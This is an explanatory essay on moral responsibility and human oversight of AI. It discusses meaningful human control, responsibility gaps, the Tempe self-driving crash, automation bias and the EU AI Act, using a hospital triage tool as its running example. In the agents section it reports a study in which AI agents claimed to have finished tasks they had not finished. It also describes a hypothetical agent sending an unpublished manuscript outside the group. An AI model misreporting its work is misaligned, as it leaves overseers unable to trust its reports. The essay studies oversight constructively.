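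The same driver can be in the loop for some of a car's functions and on or out of the loop for others, so it would be misleading to say simply that the car has a human in the loop. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a car asks before it changes lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses new routes by itself to avoid traffic, but the driver can override it and is therefore on the loop for routing. It also brakes by itself in an emergency, too quickly for anyone to intervene. The driver is still on the loop for braking if they can set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, and out of the loop if they can't.

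The human's position can also vary with the mode a machine is in. Human Rights Watch describes the SGR-1, a South Korean sentry robot that needed a human command to fire but reportedly also had an automatic mode. After an accident, investigators would need to know which mode it was in.

At the hospital, the same nurse might type in a patient's symptoms, have two minutes to override the rank, and also sit on the committee that writes the tool's rules. The nurse would be in the loop for the first task and on it for the other two. Combining these jobs can make it harder for people to notice their own mistakes. Baum and Laux suggest having an independent reviewer check the overall pattern of decisions, or designing the system to show when the person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

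### What position leaves open

The receptionist who correctly enters the stroke patient's symptoms is also in the loop in all three versions of triage, if the process starts with that entry and nobody else can make it. This role makes the receptionist a cause of the result, but blame also requires control and knowledge.

Suppose two hospitals use AI to rank patients by urgency and require a nurse to approve each rank. At the first, the screen shows only a name and a number, and the nurse has eight seconds for each patient. At the second, the nurse can read the symptoms and has time to walk over and look at the patient. Both nurses approve a low rank for a patient with clear signs of a stroke. Both are in the loop, but only the second had a real chance to judge the rank. The first nurse might be to blame for not reporting an impossible workload, but hardly for failing to recognize the stroke.

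A nurse on the loop may have a better chance to judge than either of them, if the hospital provides the patient's notes, enough time and the authority to override. Moving a nurse from approving ranks to overriding them therefore doesn't automatically make the nurse less open to blame. The blame would be for letting a bad rank stand instead of for approving one, which may be just as serious because the nurse has a duty to look after the people in the waiting room.

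People who are out of the loop when the tool ranks a patient may still have chosen the tool and its limits. Suppose the board knows the tool misses some heart attacks, and removes the nurse's review to save money. The board is reckless, even though no member sees the rank that leads to a patient's death. If the board instead removed the review because careful trials showed that it made triage slower and no safer, the board may not be to blame at all. Singer makes a related point when he says that the human part in C-RAM's decision lies mainly in programming the system.

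Crootof and colleagues argue that looking only at an individual decision hides many of the people who shape it, including those who design the system, select its training data, decide what question it should answer and act on the result. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on how we describe the task. A lift passenger is in the loop if the lift's task includes choosing the floor, but if the task is only to move between floors, nobody is, because lifts no longer have operators.

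The same is true of triage. If the process ends when the patient gets a rank, the nurse is out of the loop in the third version. If it ends when the patient receives treatment, whoever has to call the patient in is in the loop in every version. Both descriptions of the system are true, and the hospital's choice between them does not make anyone more or less blameworthy. An inquiry can use the loop positions to find out whose action might have changed the patient's place in the queue, but it then has to ask what those people understood and could realistically have done.

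## Meaningful human control: tracking reasons and tracing conduct to people

A nurse with eight seconds to approve each rank is in the loop but has little real control. Campaigners and diplomats met the same problem with autonomous weapons and began to demand *meaningful human control*, so that people would stay in charge of decisions to use force and responsible for them. But nobody had worked out what made control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions that do not depend on a person's position in the loop. *Tracking* concerns what the system responds to, and *tracing* concerns who understands it.

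### From guidance control to machines

Both conditions come from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, which requires a person's decision-making to be responsive to reasons and to be their own. Suppose a woman with severe agoraphobia sees someone in the street who needs help. She knows she ought to go out, but her phobia stops her, so her decision-making is not responsive enough to reasons for her to be blamed. Brainwashed people fail the second requirement because they respond to someone else's reasons. According to Fischer and Ravizza, people take ownership of how they decide partly by recognizing that it affects the world and that others may judge them for it. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because they chose to rely on chance.

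Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory from a single mind to everything through which people act, including machines. On their view, the triage tool is part of how the hospital decides who waits, so we can ask whether that whole arrangement responds to reasons and whether anyone has made it their own.

To meet the tracking condition, a system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and people must be able to verify that it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain responsiveness by what the system would do if things were different. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and it had learned to detect the snow. Its answers were usually right, but it would have called a husky in the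 snow a wolf.

A triage tool therefore tracks the relevant reasons only if it would have ranked the same patient higher with more dangerous symptoms, and would change its ranking if the doctors had good reason to change their priorities. It does not have to be infallible, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold, which depends on the setting. For example, a hospital robot should respond more to a person's distress than a shop robot should.

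To meet the tracing condition, a system must have at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it who satisfies both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have "legitimate moral reactions" toward them because of what the system does and their own role.

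At least one person must satisfy both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends misuse, yet there is arguably a responsibility gap.

### Four versions of triage

The hospital could meet both conditions, only one of them, or neither.

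Suppose first that the tool's rankings take effect immediately, without human review. The head of the emergency department has studied the test results, keeps the tool away from cases it handles badly, and knows that people will hold her accountable for its rankings. The tool ranks patients by how much waiting would harm them, and the ranking changes when she changes the department's priorities. The tool meets both conditions, although no human is in the loop for any patient.

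In another version, the tool meets the tracking condition but not the tracing condition. The supplier's engineers know nobody has tested it on children, but they assume the hospital will use it only for adults. The hospital's director expects to answer for the tool but believes from the supplier's sales pitch that it works for everyone. As long as the patients are adults, it ranks them well. When a child with meningitis arrives, nobody who knows about the problem thinks it is their job to prevent it.

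The third version meets only the tracing condition. In the training data, the sickest patients usually came by ambulance, so the tool learned to rank people mainly by how they arrived. A man having a stroke gets a low rank because his daughter drove him in, and worse symptoms would not have raised it. The lead engineer discovered the flaw a month ago. She understands how it could harm patients and that they would be right to blame her, but she keeps putting off the repair. The tool is not under meaningful human control, but the engineer can still be blamed.

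In the last version, the tool has the same flaw, but nobody has noticed it. The engineers who built the tool have left the supplier, and their successors cannot explain how it works. A nurse must approve every rank but sees only a name and a number, while the director assumes that the nurse's approval makes the tool safe. The tool meets neither condition, even though the nurse is in the loop.

People disagree about whether weapons could be like the first version. Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this is not always necessary, but they agree with Asaro about the weapons of 2018. Those weapons could not adapt to a changing battlefield or apply the laws of war, so they would have failed the tracking condition if they had started attacks there unsupervised.

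### Which reasons, and whose

People usually have several reasons at once for wanting a machine to do something. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place these reasons on a scale. *Proximal* reasons are simple and close in time to the machine's behaviour, such as a driver's intention to steer right. *Distal* reasons are more general and remote, such as the plan to get home safely. Laws and social norms are more distal still, so lawmakers can have some control over a car they never see.

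Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck. The car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons. It drove itself because he had switched on the autopilot, and it would have slowed down if he had braked. But the car failed to respond to his wish to arrive alive, because it did not detect the truck and was not designed to recognize that he was in no position to take over. It could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings.

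A triage tool can fail in the same way. If it moves a patient up whenever the nurse presses a button, it responds to the nurse's proximal reasons. But if its own ranking does not serve the hospital's aim of treating the sickest patients first, a busy nurse will not be able to press the button often enough to correct the ranking.

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is what moves a person to act, while a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because guidance control does. Drug addicts respond to motivating reasons, since they act on their desires, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the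 good reasons for stopping.

This matters when people use a machine for bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot follow the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They say the weapon meets both conditions because it does what the commander wants, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. If tracking concerns only good reasons, the weapon fails the tracking condition. But the commander is to blame either way, so on Veluwenkamp's reading a system's failure to track reasons does not excuse the people who use it.

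Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that machines should always ignore bad reasons. Suppose a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that an adult's right to decide where to go is itself a normative reason.

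Kozlovski's main objection is harder to answer. Good reasons often don't show which option is best, for example when someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. They may also not show whether a patient in agony should go ahead of one who is calm but in slightly more danger. The triage tool has to put one of them first. Requiring it to track the relevant reasons doesn't settle which, so somebody has to decide, or the order will be accidental.

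It can also be unclear whose reasons the tool is tracking. Many consequentialists think that moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, which means that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If so, the fact that the stroke patient will die without treatment gives the engineer as much reason as the nurse to want him treated first. A tool that tracks this reason tracks everyone's, so we can't use the tracking condition to find out who is responsible. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is to use tracking only to judge whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible. The case of the engineer who put off the repair supports this view, because she is to blame even though her tool doesn't respond to the reasons that matter.

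### Properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four more practical properties:

1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, and it stays within it. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify where a system ought to operate. The hospital might forbid using its tool to decide who gets the last intensive care bed, even if the tool would be good at it.
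2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. This would not be true if a low rank meant only "less urgent than the others here", but the nurse took it to mean "safe to wait for four hours".
3. The people involved have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. People can link what the AI does to human decisions. Those who make morally important decisions know at the time that they are responsible for them, and investigators can later work back from a harm to the decisions that led to it.

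Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and the researchers do not say how much of each is needed. They acknowledge that the fourth property may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, which requires a person with the right understanding but not a record of every relevant decision.

The third property that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose includes a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems: responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. Suppose a nurse can see that a patient is having a stroke but is not allowed to change the order of the queue. If the hospital holds the nurse responsible for the order, responsibility exceeds authority. If the nurse may change the order but sees only names and numbers, authority exceeds ability. Cavalcante Siebert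 and colleagues give the similar example of a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off on the AI's recommendations.

The hospital can correct either mismatch by giving the nurse more authority or more information, or by not holding the nurse responsible for the order. Writing the duty more clearly into the nurse's contract would not correct either one.

### Whether architecture can prevent gaps

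Many people want meaningful human control because they hope it will prevent responsibility gaps. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Responsibility gaps arise because nobody had enough control over a harm, or because nobody could have foreseen it.
2. A control architecture can ensure that someone has both control and foresight.
3. The control and foresight that it provides are the kind that blame requires.
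4. So a control architecture can prevent responsibility gaps.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions for meaningful human control. But this argument works only if an architecture that meets both conditions provides everything blame requires, apart from the fault itself.

If any harm with nobody to blame counts as a responsibility gap, the first premise is too narrow. In the stroke case, the board had control and foresight, but nobody was to blame for the death because using the tool was justified. At most, an architecture can prevent the gaps that arise merely because people lack control or foresight. That would still be valuable, since Matthias was worried about gaps of this kind.

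The second premise is plausible only if the people who design the architecture are free to reject a system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off immediately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can judge all this just because official procedures require it, and recommend training as well as rules.

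Changing a system's surroundings can also help it meet the tracking condition. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still meet the condition on roads that cyclists never use. Similarly, the hospital could send children to a separate desk.

When a system is opaque, it may be hard to find anyone who understands it well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Kozlovski discusses a case from Baum and others in which Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects an applicant on the advice of a hiring tool. The tool is biased against Black women, but it gives no explanations, and Herbert reasonably trusts it because it is accredited. Kozlovski concludes that although Herbert makes the final decision, he is not directly responsible for the discrimination. An organization cannot satisfy the tracing condition just by naming someone like Herbert as the responsible person.

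Responsibility may instead trace back to the people who built or accredited the tool. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that pilots, for example, should check beforehand that a cockpit's automated systems will let them do their duty, but they have to rely on engineers and inspectors, who may be responsible for an accident if they did their jobs badly. If nobody understands a system well enough, it fails the tracing condition, and the person who decided to use it anyway may be to blame for that decision.

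The third premise faces a different problem, because the tracing condition seems to assume the responsibility it is supposed to establish. It requires someone to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them. But if blame is one of those reactions, it is legitimate only toward someone who is responsible. Tracing can therefore ensure that the head of the emergency department knows she is responsible for what the tool does only if she already is. If she isn't, telling her that people will blame her does not make the blame fair.

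Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that her responsibility has another source. They think whether we can fairly hold people responsible depends partly on their position in a recognized system of duties. The head of the department accepted a post that includes supervising the tool, and she has the knowledge and authority to do it. Knowing this makes her more likely to act before anyone is hurt, which they consider an essential purpose of tracing. This reply avoids the circle, but it makes her responsibility depend on her duties, authority and ability. If the hospital gave her a duty she could not carry out, knowing about it would not make her blameworthy. Tracing is therefore fair only if it includes the rule about authority and ability.

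Even a fair architecture does not determine how much blame each person deserves. The tracing condition requires at least one suitable person, but several people may qualify. Veluwenkamp quotes a study of automated trucks that bases the degree of responsibility on tracking, so drivers are fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions. This cannot be right for blame, because a careful doctor is not more blameworthy for an accident when her tool carries out her intentions perfectly.

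Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest that people with more control carry more responsibility. But an engineer usually has more control over the tool than a nurse does, and if the engineer was careful while the nurse saw the signs of a stroke and ignored them, the nurse deserves more of the blame. The rule is more useful as an upper limit on responsibility. It shows when someone bears too much, but we still have to ask what each person did wrong.

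The hardest test is an error nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the head of the department has done everything she should, and the tool meets both conditions. It then ranks a patient too low because two of his medicines together hide the signs of a heart attack, an effect no doctor knew about. If this counted as a failure to track the relevant reasons, and so as a lack of meaningful human control, only a system that never made a serious mistake would qualify, and the hospital could never know in advance whether its tool did.

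It seems better to set a reasonable threshold, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do. By that standard, the tool was under meaningful human control but still made a mistake, and nobody is to blame. A good architecture cannot prevent this gap, though it can prevent gaps that arise because the wrong people hold the knowledge and authority.

### Agents that act all day

Triage consists of separate decisions that a person could in principle review. An AI agent may take hundreds of small actions to complete a task, and checking each one would defeat the purpose of using the agent. Baum and colleagues propose that people control such agents mainly by anticipatory oversight, which means setting the terms of an agent's work before it starts.

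In their example, the head of a research group uses an agent to answer messages and arrange meetings. The agent declines meetings only for good reasons, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision. It also sends an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asks for it, and then to several others. Each action fits the researcher's proximal reasons, but together they go against her distal reasons, which include her duty to her students and the confidentiality of unpublished work.

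Baum and colleagues would have her write these distal reasons into a *normative agenda*, which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, and what it should consider when the rules do not settle a case. The agenda also lists the situations in which the agent must stop and ask her. It might have to ask, for example, before sending an unpublished manuscript outside the group. This adds to ordinary supervision because she decides in advance when a person has to step in.

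No one can write a complete agenda on the first try, so Baum and colleagues describe a repeating cycle. In the specification phase, the researcher writes the agenda, and the agent then works within it. In the inspection phase, she reads the records, looking for patterns as well as individual mistakes. She may discover that she cares about something she never wrote down, such as seeing students before journalists, and she revises the agenda before the next round.

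The cycle works only if the software can represent reasons that have exceptions, and does not reduce everything to a fixed list of rules. It must also keep records that a person can realistically read, and it must put changes into effect before the next inspection.

When something goes wrong, the cycle helps to show who has to answer for it. The researcher, who uses the agent under her own authority, is the *deployer*, and the company that developed it is the *provider*.

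| Type of failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The researcher never tells the agent that students matter more than journalists. | The researcher |
| Translation | She writes this into the agenda, but the software cannot turn it into something the agent can follow. | The provider |
| Compliance | The software represents the rule correctly, but the agent breaks it. | The provider |
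| Inspection | Nobody notices that the agent keeps turning students away. | The researcher if she did not read the records, or the provider if they were unreadable |
| None | The agenda and the software were adequate, but the agent still caused harm. | The researcher, without being at fault |

This arrangement makes the demand for foresight more reasonable. The researcher has to write an agenda that protects what her job requires her to protect, and inspect the agent's work as often as the risks demand, but she does not have to predict which message will cause harm. She may be to blame in the ordinary way if she neglects either task. If she does both well and harm still occurs, she owes only an explanation, under the strict form of answerability that Kiener defends.

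Baum and colleagues say that this closes the responsibility gap, but it closes only the gap in answerability. They accept that a translation or compliance failure may be a malfunction that is not clearly anyone's fault. The provider would then have to explain what happened, but there might still be nobody to blame.

They also use the researcher's job to answer Veluwenkamp's question about whose reasons a system tracks. Anyone might have a reason to want students supervised, but she has a special reason because they are her students. An agent that follows her agenda therefore tracks her reasons in particular. This works well when one person has a distinctive role, but it would help less in an emergency department, where the doctors and nurses all have a duty to the same patients. Baum and colleagues limit their account of responsibility to a single person supervising one or more agents. They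 leave aside agents that negotiate with one another and deployments where several people share oversight.

They do not claim that current agents are ready for this kind of control. They cite a 2026 study in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so inspection would be unreliable if the researcher depended on an agent's own reports. If effective oversight of a high-risk agent requires an agenda that the software cannot yet support, they think people should postpone using the agent.

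Even with better software, the researcher could write an agenda, file the inspection records and never seriously look at either. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this would create an illusion of control. They also note that the cycle takes time and attention, and that an employer or funder may dictate part of the agenda. A researcher with no time to inspect and little say over the rules could end up answering for choices that other people made.

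## When the overseer has the blame but not the control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares some machine operators to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A *moral crumple zone* is a person, usually the nearest operator, who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Elish thinks this is more than scapegoating, because the way people design and certify a system can produce it without anyone intending it. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. All 228 people on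 board died. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. The rules did not cover failures in the handover, so only the crew could count as having failed.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see the error, and the public did not hear of the accidents until nearly two years after the first one. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has worked out what happened.

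### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car running software that Uber was developing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

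| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", without predicting that she will cross its lane | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Is about to look up |
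| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |

The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met people doing so. Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

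All this left the safety driver as the main safeguard, but she was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

It also listed failures by Uber that contributed to the crash. Five months earlier, the company had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Even so, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them, so it knew that drivers' attention was a problem when it made their attention the main safeguard. The division had no dedicated safety manager. Other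 contributing factors were Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

The NTSB does not assign blame, but prosecutors had to decide whom to charge. In 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. She received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

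The safety driver could probably have prevented the death by doing her job, so she is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. She chose to watch the show, which was reckless however badly Uber had designed the car. But her fault does not reduce Uber's. Elish, writing before the indictment, notes that Tempe's police chief suggested soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault. The investigation later showed that this was much too generous to the company. The blame the driver received may have been fair, but the people who removed the other safeguards received too little.

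If the safety driver had been daydreaming after an hour of watching the car drive itself well, she would still have failed to notice Herzberg. It would have been much harder to blame her, even though Uber's failures would have been the same.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that people oversee AI mainly to reduce its risks. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has all of the following:

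- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

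Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

Suppose the triage tool gives a low rank to a patient with clear signs of a stroke, and the nurse has to approve the ranking. The nurse can press "reject", but if the patient reappears a minute later with the same rank, the button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and the nurse has no causal power. Even with a working button, the nurse would lack epistemic access if the screen showed only a name and a number. The nurse would also need to know the patient's symptoms and that the tool sometimes misses strokes.

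Self-control is less obvious. The nurse may be eleven hours into a shift, or may have spent the night approving hundreds of correct ranks. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight becomes ineffective when the job is so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander, so a hospital cannot solve the problem by telling the nurse to concentrate.

The nurse's intentions also depend partly on the hospital. Besides pressing the nurse to keep the queue moving, it might require a written report for every override but none for an approval. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who expect to have trouble justifying an override may accept a bad result instead. Greater accountability could therefore make the nurse a less effective overseer.

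Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. Here "responsible" means that we can fairly judge the nurse's performance, not that the nurse is to blame, since a nurse who meets all four conditions and does the job well deserves no blame. A nurse who approves bad ranks out of spite is therefore responsible but ineffective. If the reject button does nothing, the nurse is not responsible for the ranks.

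This account of responsibility is too lenient if we apply it only to the moment of the harm. The safety driver in Tempe did not know that anyone was on the road until about a second before the crash. She lacked epistemic access, so on a strict reading she was not responsible for avoiding Herzberg. But she lacked it because she was looking at her phone, so she was at least partly to blame for what she did not know. When an overseer fails to meet a condition, we also have to ask who caused the failure. If a nurse sees only a name and a number, the hospital is to blame for what the nurse cannot learn from them, because it gave the nurse authority without the ability to use it.

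### Why overseers stop checking

Even an overseer with a good screen and a working button may come to accept whatever the machine recommends. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. In a closely related problem, *automation complacency*, people stop monitoring a machine properly because it usually works. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency from air traffic control, aviation, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also cites research that found people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Improving the triage tool could therefore make the nurse less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

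Trusting a reliable machine is often reasonable. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies a dairy in Israel where an alarm sounds when sensors report that a milk tank is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent, which ruins the milk if the alarm is false.

A false alarm occurs about once a month across 30 tanks, so about 99.975% of alarms are correct. The operators estimated that they remembered correctly which tanks were full about 90% of the time. Together, these figures imply that when an alarm sounds and the operator believes the tank is full, the tank is empty about 99.8% of the time. Checking takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alarm is correct, while flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The best policy is to obey every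 alarm, because checking whenever operators had doubts would cost an average of about 748 shekels per check in delays and save only about 11 shekels' worth of milk.

Douer and colleagues then asked five employees to judge some imagined incidents. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alarm and the dairy lost 10,000 shekels. The control room operator among the five thought the imagined operator had little responsibility for the loss, but the shift supervisor held the imagined operator fully responsible, and the finance chief and the quality manager gave similar answers. In another incident, the operator doubted an alarm, checked it and found it was correct. Most of the five approved of the check, but three still held the operator responsible for the delay. Five people are too few to show what managers in general think, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. Still, an operator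 at this dairy might expect to be blamed whether they obey an alarm or check it first.

The managers had a better case in the first incident than the calculation suggests. The shift supervisor had filled that tank only half an hour earlier, and a tank usually lasts about four hours. A quick call to the supervisor could have prevented the loss. The calculation treats all alarms alike and compares only two options, obeying and walking to the tank. Obeying alarms can be the right policy on average, and an operator can still be at fault for obeying a particular one. Similarly, a nurse who usually has good reason to trust the tool can be at fault for trusting it when the nurse can see that a patient's face is drooping on one side.

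AI agents make checking harder because they produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which users get so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. They cite early evidence that even experienced programmers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. Some assume that an agent will do exactly what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Experts may also rely too much on an agent when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as programming in an unfamiliar language.

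Mitchell and colleagues also worry that, over months of use, an agent's users may become worse at judging its work through the same loss of practice that Bainbridge described in operators. If developers then train new models on these users' approvals, the models may learn from approvals given without thought. This last step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem. They ran no experiment, and some of their evidence is users' accounts of their own work. It is good evidence that people find agents hard to supervise, but it does not show how often poor supervision leads to serious harm.

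They conclude that developers and deployers should take on more of the work that now falls to users. Developers could build in pauses at important decisions, and deployers could rotate staff, train them to notice fatigue and make sure they keep practising their skills. At the hospital, nurses might rank some patients before seeing the tool's answer. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think first seems to reduce the influence of a machine's advice, although people like such systems less. The hospital would also have to give nurses time to do this.

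### Measuring the operator's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to what a system does. Their measure uses *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of zero. The formula is:

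Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system takes, and Y is the machine's part, which includes what it measured, inferred and recommended. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. The score is 0 if the machine's part completely determines the action, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the action does not depend on the machine.

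Suppose the tool ranks half the patients as urgent and half as not urgent, and the nurse reverses its ranking at random for 5% of them. The final rankings are also split evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the tool's ranking of a patient knows that there is a 95% chance that it stood and a 5% chance that the nurse reversed it. The remaining uncertainty is:

H(Z | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

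The nurse's score is therefore about 0.29. If the nurse reversed only 1% of the rankings, it would be about 0.08. The score is higher than the share of patients whose ranking the nurse changed, because even rare changes add much uncertainty when nobody can predict them.

This nurse gets a higher score by overriding the tool at random, which is a terrible way to treat patients. Another nurse might also change 5% of the rankings, but only those the tool got wrong. If those errors were split evenly between urgent and non-urgent patients, this excellent nurse would get the same score as the careless one. A nurse who ignored the tool and tossed a coin for each patient would score 1.

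The score can also understate a person's influence. If the nurse reversed every ranking, anyone who knew the tool's answer could predict the final one, so the score would be 0 even though the nurse had put every patient in the wrong group. The formula measures how much of the result we cannot predict from the machine's part. This is often a useful guide to a person's influence, but it does not measure blame. Douer and Meyer present the formula as a measure of causal responsibility, and their application of it assumes a rational operator who knows how good the machine is, which rules out nurses like these.

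Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that distinguishes targets from other objects, with an operator who has some independent information and always makes the final decision. For the values they chose, the operator's score falls below 0.2 when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, and is close to 0 when it is three times as good. The score is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only stop it, because the model leaves out time pressure. They warn that keeping a person with so little influence in the loop can expose that person to unjustified liability.

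The dairy operator who obeys every alarm has a score of 0, because the alarms are enough to predict what the operator will do. This makes it unfair to hold the operator responsible for every flushed tank, but the low score does not excuse an operator who ignores milk overflowing from a tank. An attentive nurse can also score low by agreeing with a tool that is nearly always right. The hospital could use the measure to find overseers who seem to have little influence, but it would then have to look at what they were able to see and do.

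### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and the list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients. Article 14 is mainly about how the provider designs the system. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must make it possible for overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

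- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the tool performs and keep its automatic records for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a serious risk, it must tell the provider and suspend use.

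The original 2024 text applied these duties to systems on the list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. AI in products that already needed an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, had until 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so hospitals can't safely rely on the original dates to know when they must comply.

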